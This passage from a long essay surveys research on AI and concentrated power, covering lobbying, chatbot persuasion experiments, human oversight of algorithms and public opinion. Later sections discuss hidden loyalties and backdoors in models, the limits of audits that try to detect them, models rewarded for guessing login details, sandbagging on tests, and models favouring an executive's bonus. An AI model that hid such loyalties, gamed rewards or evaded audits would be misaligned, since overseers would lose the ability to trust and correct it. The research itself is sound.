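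Even a perfect count would miss some repression. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes beating or arresting protesters from stopping a protest before it starts, for example by closing a square. It uses security alerts about planned protests, which could help show what a government prevented. The alerts would still miss plans that nobody dared to announce.

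### Lobbying and election spending

American law requires companies to report how much they spend on lobbying the federal government. According to OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks money in politics, 458 organisations lobbied on AI in 2023 and 648 in 2024. OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Over the same years, Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000 and then to about $3 million.

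Larger technology companies spend far more. Meta, for example, reported spending about $26 million on lobbying in 2025. But companies don't have to break down the total by subject, so nobody outside Meta knows how much went to lobbying on AI rather than on taxes, privacy or children's safety. The reports also leave out much of what a company can offer officials, including technical advice, early access to models and the prospect of a job.

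Election spending has grown faster. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. Meta prepared to spend $65 million on state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. These sums could decide a close primary election, but the donors are partly working against one another, so treating the total as a single industry's influence would exaggerate what any one company can buy.

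Spending is also a poor measure of what lobbying achieves. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although much of the industry wanted the ban. In December President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The vote suggests that the industry is weak and the order suggests that it is strong, but neither shows what officials would have done without the lobbying. Some politicians oppose regulation for their own reasons.

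None of these data test Zingales's prediction that a larger market share brings more political control. A test would have to follow companies as their market positions changed and compare the decisions they tried to influence. It would also need a source of chance variation, like the weather in the research on China, because a favourable law can be a cause of a company's larger market share as well as a result of it. Agrawal and colleagues list lobbying expenditure among the data that economists still need to collect for research on AI and politics.

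### What insiders say about regulatory capture

Interviews can reveal forms of influence that don't appear in spending reports. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. Fifteen said that companies influence which problems policymakers discuss, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. Nine described companies' control over information, and seven said that officials may defer to industry figures because of their status.

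The experts worried that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that gave some goals too much weight. Agenda-setting is particularly hard to detect in other data, because there is no vote to count when nobody makes a proposal. But 17 interviews can't show how common capture is. They record what experts believe, and someone who dislikes a policy may be quick to see industry influence behind it. Officials' calendars, draft laws and records of job changes could help check the experts' accounts.

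### Whether companies keep their voluntary promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about AI, including testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed scoring scheme to rate each company on public evidence that it kept them. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

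A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security could receive one. A company that publishes a good policy and ignores it could also score high. The scores therefore measure disclosure better than conduct. Disclosure still matters for accountability, because outsiders can't question security measures that nobody has described.

Newer assessments don't suggest much improvement. In the 2025 edition of the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, researchers from Stanford and other universities scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40, partly because the companies and questions changed. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, a panel of experts graded eight companies, and none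 got higher than a C+. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation and chose what the panel would grade, so these grades are less neutral than the transparency scores.

Outside auditors could check things these scores don't measure, such as whether a company's staff follow its security policy. The White House accord of September 2026 promises such audits, but it is voluntary too. An auditor who sees only the systems a company chooses to show could still miss an undisclosed model, or a secret loyalty in a disclosed one.

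## Experiments and surveys

In Hadshar's fictional story about Apex AI, the merger goes through because officials don't question the company's economic models and citizens believe what their AI advisers tell them. Researchers can run experiments to test whether real people behave in these ways. They can also use surveys to learn who the public thinks should control AI, which contracts and spending records don't show.

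### Persuasion in a single conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The models were instructed to argue for one side of an issue from a list of 707. On average, opinions moved 9.4 points further than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Among participants who talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

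Facts worked better than psychological techniques. Models told to supply evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. About 19% of the claims the researchers checked were inaccurate, but this rose to almost 30% in the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because a model told to make up information was no more convincing. The models probably made more mistakes because they were making so many claims.

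These experiments give mixed evidence on who would benefit from AI persuasion. The researchers estimated that ten times as much training compute would make a model only 1.6 points more persuasive, less than the 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o that had received different further training. They also made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o by having it draft at least twelve replies at each turn and send the one that another model rated most convincing. A small political group could do the same, but it would have to find people willing to talk to its chatbot. A leading AI company already has hundreds of millions of users.

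Another set of experiments, by Lin and colleagues, took place around real elections. Before the 2024 American presidential election, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The experiments measured preference on a 100-point scale, so a three-point shift doesn't mean that 3% of people changed their vote. According to Science in Poland, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. Smithsonian Magazine reported that the shifts in Canada and Poland averaged about ten points.

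Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the chatbots' effect in the American experiment was larger than a typical political advertisement's, and that about a third of it remained after a month. Chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, although all had instructions to stick to the facts.

Researchers disagree about whether conversation itself makes AI more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the British experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text. Both teams found little or no benefit from tailoring messages to the reader.

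### Actions, and competition with human persuaders

Persuasion matters more when people act on it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The strategies that changed the most minds didn't produce the most signatures, and of the eight tested, supplying facts was the least effective at getting people to sign. Most of the signatures the chatbots gained came from people who already agreed with the petition. For someone trying to gain power, mobilising existing supporters may be more useful than converting opponents.

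*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

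Human campaigners can refuse to argue for a cause, but a chatbot may argue for any side. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) assigned chatbots to argue about immigration or the minimum wage, and no chatbot refused in their first experiment. Both positions are ordinary political views, so the result doesn't show whether a chatbot would campaign for a coup.

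### Persuasion in everyday use

In all of these experiments, the researchers paid people to have a political conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly instructed some participants' assistants to argue against their user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants kept the normal assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

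| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a hypothetical vote (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The one-point change in the vote was too small to distinguish from zero, partly because the assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants in the covert group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss economics. But this can't be the whole explanation, since participants whose earlier conversations offered the most chances got more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest and were no more persuaded. Passing remarks seem to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

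Users in the covert group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that ChatGPT persuaded people less if they had just read that it was politically biased. The prospect of losing users could restrain a company, but only while users have another assistant to switch to.

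This is strong evidence against the idea that whoever controls a popular chatbot can easily control public opinion. A small effect could still decide a close vote. If half the electorate used the same assistant and the one-point estimate were right, support for a proposal would rise by half a point, enough to pass one that would otherwise have received 49.7%. A company could also do more than Velez and colleagues did, such as training a model to be persuasive instead of only instructing it, pushing a general political outlook instead of one policy, or choosing biased sources. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could detect much of this by regularly asking chatbots the same questions and comparing the answers.

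The experiment is less reassuring about officials. A minister who asks an AI adviser whether to approve a merger has raised the subject and wants a long answer, so the exchange is more like the open conversation than the covert one. Someone seeking power might need to persuade only fifty officials rather than fifty million voters. None of these experiments tested officials advised by a system they use every day.

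### Whether reviewers correct faulty advice

Many laws assume that an official will catch an AI system's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents that require or recommend human review of algorithmic decisions. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably catch the mistakes, and that requiring them to try makes matters worse, because agencies can feel justified in adopting faulty algorithms and blame junior staff for the errors.

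The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Newer experiments suggest it is real but varies widely. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) found no sign of it among 1,345 Dutch civil servants. But the study took place soon after a scandal over the Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud, which may have made the civil servants unusually careful.

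*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets gave an answer, received advice labelled as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right, and since about half of the advice was wrong, the rates for wrong advice alone would be roughly twice as high.

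Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of the practice questions right, compared with 52% for the public, so they had less reason to doubt themselves. The public sample also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made similar mistakes when they estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice led them to correct a wrong judgement in 29 of 560 assessments and to abandon a right one in 38, so they did slightly worse on this measure with the advice than without it.

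Reviewers can also be too ready to overrule a machine. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, found that they often reject algorithmic recommendations. Some judges do better than the algorithm, but one study of sentencing found that a defendant's race, age and employment helped predict when judges would depart from its advice. Frequent overruling therefore doesn't show that a reviewer is catching errors.

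### Power to overrule and ability to notice

A reviewer may have the legal right to reject a recommendation but be unable to tell that it is wrong. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) removed nearly every practical obstacle to noticing an error. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with each answer already marked right or wrong, along with a plainly incorrect total score. The teachers could enter any score they liked.

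Teachers saw a suggested score of 5 out of 10 for work that deserved an 8. Their own scores were still off by about 1.4 points on average when the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's, and by 22% more when it was labelled as an AI system's. When the work deserved only a 2, the label on the same suggestion made no clear difference. Teachers seem to have found an AI system's score more believable when it was too low than when it was too high. If officials react the same way, they may be worst at correcting errors that harm people, such as a wrongly refused benefit.

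In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an experiment with 2,784 people described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work. An official who has to write a page of reasons to overrule a system, but can approve its advice with one click, is in the same position.

AI advice can also stop people from recognising what they don't know. In an experiment reported in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, AI advice cut the share of people who answered "I don't know" from 44% to 3%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Warnings may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been warned said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of the others, but the two groups gave similar estimates of how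 often the AI was wrong.

Better AI could make errors harder to notice. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people miss more errors when a machine is consistently accurate. An official who reviews 20 cases a day from a system that makes one error in 1,000 will be shown an error about once every 50 working days. In several of these experiments, the researchers wrote the supposed AI advice themselves. A current model can also defend its recommendation when a reviewer questions it, and the experiments with debaters suggest that it would argue well.

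Deliberate abuse may not be visible in any single case. Suppose a tax agency's AI system selects 1,000 people for audit, and 90 of them are critics of the government. If critics make up only 3% of taxpayers, random selection would have picked about 30. An official who reviews 20 of the files will see about two critics rather than one or none, and each file may contain a plausible reason for an audit. Only someone with access to all 1,000 files could see the pattern.

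Green's alternative, institutional oversight, fits this problem better. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify doing so in writing, show evidence that any human review works, and get public approval. That could prevent an agency from relying on reviewers who can't do the job. It would offer less protection against a government that secretly changed the system after approval, so auditors would also need continuing access to complete records.

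### Who the public wants in charge

Officials could more easily justify strict oversight of AI if the public wanted it. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They showed respondents pairs of invented proposals that differed at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies made the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

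| Country | Main aim | Who makes the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
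| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

Safety had the largest effect on which proposals people chose. Across all countries, they chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than proposals that favoured innovation. The preference for governments over companies was about a quarter as strong. International control had the least support in China and the United States, whose agreement it would need most.

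The format of a survey question can change the apparent result. When Lundgren and Tallberg made people choose between two proposals, respondents preferred government rules to self-regulation by companies. When they asked people to rate each proposal separately from 1 to 7, even self-regulation scored above the midpoint. A company could accurately cite the ratings to say that the public supports self-regulation, while a campaigner could accurately cite the choices to say that the public prefers government control. Preferences also varied by subject. Respondents preferred government rules for AI in policing and warfare but had no clear preference for AI in the workplace.

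American polls show a similar demand for rules. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep safety rules for AI even if that slowed its development. When the Pew Research Center polled Americans in August 2024, 58% worried that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far. But 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly.

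Support for regulation does not imply consent to concentrated state power. Lundgren and Tallberg asked who should write rules, not whether one agency should be able to inspect every company or whether a government should own the most capable models. Most people have also had little reason to think about such choices, so their answers could change quickly after an accident or a scandal.

### Citizens' assemblies and public input

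Some organisations have tried to get more considered opinions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. About half of the principles overlapped with those Anthropic already used. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the public's principles. In tests, it showed less social bias than a model trained on the company's own principles and performed as well in language and mathematics. But when Anthropic released Claude 3 the next year, it reported adding only one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights.

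OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers. In August 2025 it revised its published rules for model behavior, adopting some of the changes that the responses suggested and postponing or rejecting others. In both cases the public had more influence over how a chatbot behaves than over the company's power. Neither company asked whether it should build a more capable model, and either could have ignored the public's responses.

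A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly chosen people who hear evidence, debate it and make recommendations. Belgium held a 60-member assembly on AI in early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. But negotiators had already agreed on the EU's AI Act in December 2023, so the assembly came too late to shape the most important European law on the subject.

Assemblies on other subjects have had more effect when a binding decision followed. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country relax its constitutional ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate assembly "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. Neither assembly could make law. An assembly on AI would come closer to oversight if a company or government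 had to answer its recommendations publicly before making a decision, though a court or parliament would still have to enforce that requirement.

### From short experiments to institutions

Most of these experiments lasted minutes and tested people one at a time, whereas claims about concentrated power concern institutions over many years. Long-term effects can't be estimated by multiplying the short-term result, because the effect of a persuasive conversation shrinks by more than half within a month, and Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that covert persuasion built up over eight weeks. Even eight weeks is short, though, compared with growing up with the same AI adviser.

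In an election, a rival party can respond with its own chatbots, and if both sides' chatbots are equally persuasive, much of their effect may cancel out. If one company supplies everyone's assistant, nobody may be able to respond. An experiment with a single chatbot can't distinguish between these situations, which have very different consequences for power.

Oversight may change even more over time. The teachers in Greece had almost 20 years' experience on average and had learned to mark work without AI. An agency that automates its decisions might stop training people to make them, and in ten years its reviewers might never have done the job themselves. Managers might also start to judge reviewers by speed, putting those who question the system at a disadvantage. But a public scandal could make a whole civil service more careful, as may have happened in the Netherlands.

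In a longer experiment, a government introducing an AI system in 200 local offices could choose at random which offices received it first, plant known errors in its advice and record over several years how many the staff caught. But researchers would need the government's permission, and a government that intended to misuse the system would have good reason to refuse.

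## How this work compares with technical safety research

Technical safety researchers rarely need a government's permission for their experiments, because they can question a copy of a model as often as they like. Like economists, lawyers and political scientists, they have to deal with models that someone has tampered with for their own benefit. In the Apex story by 80,000 Hours, the government council's AI systems secretly further Apex's interests, and less advanced models can't detect this.

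### A hidden loyalty in government

Suppose every ministry uses the same model to draft rules and compare bids for contracts, and the model has a hidden bias towards the company that built it. A technical researcher would ask whether an audit could detect the bias. An economist would ask who gains from hiding it. A lawyer would ask who has the right to inspect the model and what remedy follows, and a political scientist would ask who would act on the audit's findings.

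Suppose the ministries award 1,000 software contracts a year, worth $50 million each, and the developer wins 22% of them instead of the 20% it would have won in fair competition. The 20 extra contracts bring in $1 billion, or $200 million in profit at a 20% margin. If discovery would cost the company $5 billion in penalties and lost business, hiding the loyalty is profitable as long as the annual chance of discovery is below 4%. A scandal would also embarrass the officials who chose the model, so they may not look very hard. The losing bidders have the best reason to investigate, but they have no access to the model.

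They couldn't learn much from the contract records either. Even if everyone knew the fair share was 20%, chance alone would produce a gap of at least two percentage points in about one year out of nine. A technical researcher with access to the model could show it the same bids thousands of times with the company names swapped, and might have an answer the same day.

A developer can turn away an outside inspector by citing trade secrets, so the government would need an audit clause in its contract, a statute or a court order. If the inspector found something, the US government could sue under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover three times its loss from a company that knowingly defrauds it. An insider can also sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money. But the government would have to prove that the company knew about the loyalty, and nobody could easily say which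 20 of the 220 contracts the company should have lost.

Someone then has to act on the finding. A minister whose department can't work without the model may prefer a quiet correction to a public one, and may doubt a finding that comes from a competitor. The Volkswagen scandal is an encouraging precedent, but a government that ran on the suspect model would be in a weaker position than the regulators were in that case. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of Volkswagen diesel cars on the road and found far more pollution than in official tests. The company blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted in September 2015 that it had installed cheating software, after regulators threatened not to approve its cars for the next model year. The measurements mattered because a regulator could keep the cars off the market and didn't depend on Volkswagen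 for its own work.

### What alignment audits can find

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The models rarely admitted to these behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of several sets of tools. Each investigation ended with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and counted as a success if any guess was right.

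The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations when it used only ordinary conversation. The best additional tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Tools that examined the model's internal workings did less well. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The success rate averaged 51% across tools for the easiest training method and 22% for the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

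Whether the agent found the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers depended largely on which tool it used. It rarely found the favouritism through conversation, and none of the tools that examined the model's internals helped. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the agent found it in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations on two of the models.

These results could understate how well audits work, because the investigator was one of Anthropic's smaller models and worked within a fixed limit. They could also overstate it. Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely. Every model in the study also had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

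When hidden loyalties are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most of an auditor's flags wrong. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) cites an AI auditor that flagged 56% of its audits of tampered models when its threshold was set to flag 1% of its audits of clean ones. That test involved only 13 models. If those rates held generally and one model in 100 had a hidden loyalty, then among 10,000 models the auditor would flag 56 of the 100 with a loyalty and 99 of the 9,900 without one. Only 36% of the flagged models would have a loyalty. A flag might justify a closer inspection, but it would not by itself meet the usual standard in American civil courts, which is that a claim must be more likely true than false. A clean result would lower the chance of a loyalty only from 1% to about 0.4%.

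The paper also describes a pilot in which an auditor judged each model on its own. The auditor flagged 2 of the 17 models that had a planted hidden rule and none of the 21 clean ones. With only 21 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 13%.

Developers also audit their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes about 4,100 sessions in which an AI investigator put the model into simulated situations. Another AI system scored the model's behaviour on several dozen measures, including whether the model was biased towards itself or Anthropic. The scores are mainly useful for comparing models. Anthropic lists blind spots in the audit, such as very long tasks, several AI systems working together, and languages other than English.

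Rare behaviour is even harder to detect. If a model favoured its developer in one conversation out of 100,000, a random sample of 4,100 conversations would have about a 4% chance of including one. Such an audit could easily miss a loyalty that mattered only in a few decisive cases. The investigator and the judge were also Claude models, so a bias shared by Anthropic's models might go unreported. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

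### How the two kinds of research differ

| | Technical safety research | Research on concentrated power and oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Object of study | AI systems | Companies, governments and the people they affect |
| Speed of feedback | Hours to months | Months to decades |
| Standard of proof | Detection and false-alarm rates | Statistical tests, the fit with a case, or a court's burden of proof |
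| Access needed | Models, training data, usage records | Contracts, court files, spending data, officials |
| Route to use | Developers change training or testing | Legislatures, courts and buyers change the rules |

The greatest advantage of technical work is fast feedback. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's staff noticed that some computer-use exercises rewarded the model for guessing login details. They wrote a new test and found that all the Claude models they had released also guessed login details. They checked every exercise of this kind and withdrew about half of them from future training. No legislature works that quickly, but the correction still came too late for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could also make it without asking anyone, because the company had set the exercises.

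Technical researchers can also plant a fault and check whether their method finds it. Political scientists who study coups can't run this kind of test, so they have to infer causes from events they didn't arrange. Technical results are therefore more certain, but only for the systems and faults tested. An auditor who finds 58% of planted behaviours in one model may find far fewer accidental ones in another, just as a theory based on coups in Ghana may not hold in Japan.

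In both fields, some researchers have more access to AI models than others. *AuditBench* used an open-weight model, but a university team that wants to audit the most capable closed models needs their developer's help. Without it, researchers can still examine what the developer publishes. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by a Norwegian research centre, judged how transparent and verifiable the company's reporting was but didn't test the models.

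Social scientists inside a company have access to much more information. *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out a programme that uses internal information to study jobs, surveillance and the concentration of AI use among companies. The programme also covers whether governments or companies should be able to slow an explosion in AI capabilities. Outsiders can't study some of these questions well without the company's data. But the company employs the researchers and controls the data, which is a poor arrangement for studying its own power.

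Social scientists can also tell technical researchers what to test. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) started from research showing that China's censors care less about criticism than about messages that help people act together. They gave ten models otherwise identical political requests set in China, in a foreign country or in a fictional place. Chinese-developed models refused much more often when the request concerned China. They also refused more when it involved mobilising people, even for peaceful support of the government. A count of refusals alone would not have revealed this pattern. The experiment can't show whether regulation, training data or the developers' own choices produced it.

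### When a model obeys a bad operator

The model in the ministries might be perfectly aligned with the company that built it. If an audit removed that loyalty and the model obeyed the government instead, a minister could openly order it to draw up a list of critics, and better alignment would only make it carry out the order more reliably.

Developers can train models to refuse certain orders no matter who gives them, as the proposal for law-following AI would require. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 requests for help with authoritarian projects, such as mass surveillance or persecuting dissidents. Claude and ChatGPT resisted all the direct requests and Gemini resisted most of them, while Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80%. All five almost always complied when the request was for routine programming on software that plainly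 served such a project. AI judges scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human ratings.

In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on a wider range of requests about power, some as ordinary as replacing one's boss. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power without taking it from anyone and 23.6% of requests to take it from someone else. When the loser would be a whole society, they refused 41.3%. But the requests excluded illegal methods, so the results don't show how the models would respond to a plan for a coup. The models also answered without reasoning first, and in a preliminary check on eight of them, reasoning made refusals less common.

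Neither test shows what an insider could do. Anthropic states that versions of its models without any safeguards exist during training, and whoever controlled such a version wouldn't face the refusals that Hall measured. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, makes the same point about company heads and powerful officials, and calls for limits outside the model. Free Systems also reports that Anthropic now uses Hall's test to train and evaluate its models, but the system card says only that the test inspired one of its measures, which covers help with coups, election tampering and political surveillance. If a developer trained on the test, a better score would be weaker evidence of how the model handles new requests, so Free Systems recommends keeping some scenarios secret.

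It is also unclear how much a model should refuse. Hall points out that a request to streamline content moderation could be ordinary administration or part of a system of repression, and the model may not know which. If it refused everything suspicious, its developer would gain the kind of veto that the Pentagon accused Anthropic of wanting. Refusal can also serve the powerful. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) argue that models trained for safety routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even when the rules are deeply unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. A model might refuse a dissident and a corrupt official alike, which would hurt the dissident more because the official has other means.

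80,000 Hours replies that there is often no trade-off between addressing the two dangers. Alignment audits make it harder for both people and AI systems to tamper with a model's goals. Good internal security can stop an employee from planting a loyalty in a model and a thief from stealing it. Published rules of behaviour let outsiders check whether a model acts as its developer promised, and Hall could not have shown that models broke such rules if companies hadn't published them.

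This reply is convincing for secret tampering, because auditors would treat the resulting flaw the same way whether a person or a training accident had caused it. It is much weaker for an order that a lawful operator gives openly. In that case, auditors would find a model that works as intended, and strong security would help the operator keep control of it. Stopping that operator would require a court, a legislature or enough colleagues who refuse to cooperate.

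### Lazar and Nelson's objection

*AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, made a broader objection. It was written by Seth Lazar, a philosopher who also co-wrote *Blind Refusal*, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had led the White House science office. They argued that technical work alone can't make AI safe, because the danger also depends on the institutions that build and use it. They also objected to letting technologists decide by themselves which risks count and whose values a system should follow. On this view, the model in the ministries could be harmless in a government with independent auditors and a free press and dangerous in one without them.

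In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the example of a model that writes a persuasive email. The model has no way to distinguish a marketing department from a fraudster, so part of the protection against fraud has to come from somewhere else, such as the recipient's email filter.

*Loyalty Capture* (2026) offers experimental support from 5,757 trials in which eight leading models advised a company on how much to invest. Models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting long-term investment to raise short-term earnings when the executive's bonus was at stake. The effect disappeared when the bonus depended on something irrelevant to the decision. Nobody had deliberately given the models a loyalty or asked for one. An audit that questioned the models without mentioning a boss would have missed this favouritism. Telling the models to disregard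 the bonus reduced the favouritism more than a general reminder about stakeholders did.

Some technical researchers argue that institutions can't govern a system that nobody knows how to control. A parliament could choose excellent goals for an AI system and still fail if engineers couldn't make the system pursue them. In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed using "alignment" only for whether a system is trying to do what its operator wants, and treating the choice of operator and goals as a separate problem. This narrower question is easier to study, and a good answer would be useful to any institution.

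Others have accepted much of the criticism. In 2023 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed evaluating AI at three levels: what a system can do, how people use it, and how it affects society. *Loyalty Capture* likewise concludes that alignment tests must include the organisation in which a model operates.

The remaining disagreement is about whether either problem, technical or political, can wait until the other is solved. Christiano's separation of the two is useful to an engineer who wants to know why a model ignores instructions, but less useful to a company deciding whether to release a method that makes models more obedient, because the effect depends on who will use the method. However, even a well-designed institution would need a way to find a model's hidden loyalties, and Lazar and Nelson's argument doesn't provide one.

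### Tools that need both

Outside evaluators need technical skill and a legal right of access. In a 2025 exercise run by Anthropic, three of four teams found a hidden objective in a model, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. A law that only let evaluators chat with a model could therefore make their work much less useful. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another exercise in which such limited access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

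Legal terms also affect what the public learns. Anthropic runs most of its tests itself and brings in outside evaluators under a framework for complying with Californian and European rules. Its system card mentions two observations by outside partners that the company can't describe without a third party's approval. A statute could require evaluators to report serious findings to a regulator whatever their contracts say, while protecting genuine trade secrets. It could also require them to record a digital fingerprint of the model they tested, so that each ministry could confirm it was running that model.

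Verifying how companies use their compute requires a similar combination. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would give an inspector a record of the training, and the inspector would repeat parts of the training to check that it produced the snapshots. If a company used 1% of its chips for an undeclared training run, an inspector who examined 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one chip used in that run, whether the company owned 50,000 chips or a million. But the calculation holds only if the company has declared all its chips and the inspector chooses which ones to examine. Engineers can design the snapshots, but the inspector's right to choose the chips has to come from a law, a contract or a treaty.

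## Who pays for the research, and what that may change

Engineers who design ways to inspect AI systems have found funding more easily than the lawyers and political scientists who study how to enforce inspections. In 2025 and 2026 the United States government cut its support for political science, economics and sociology, while AI companies began to offer social scientists some very large grants. Most of the companies' money is for research on jobs and incomes, and hardly any for research on how outsiders could check the companies.

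### Public money

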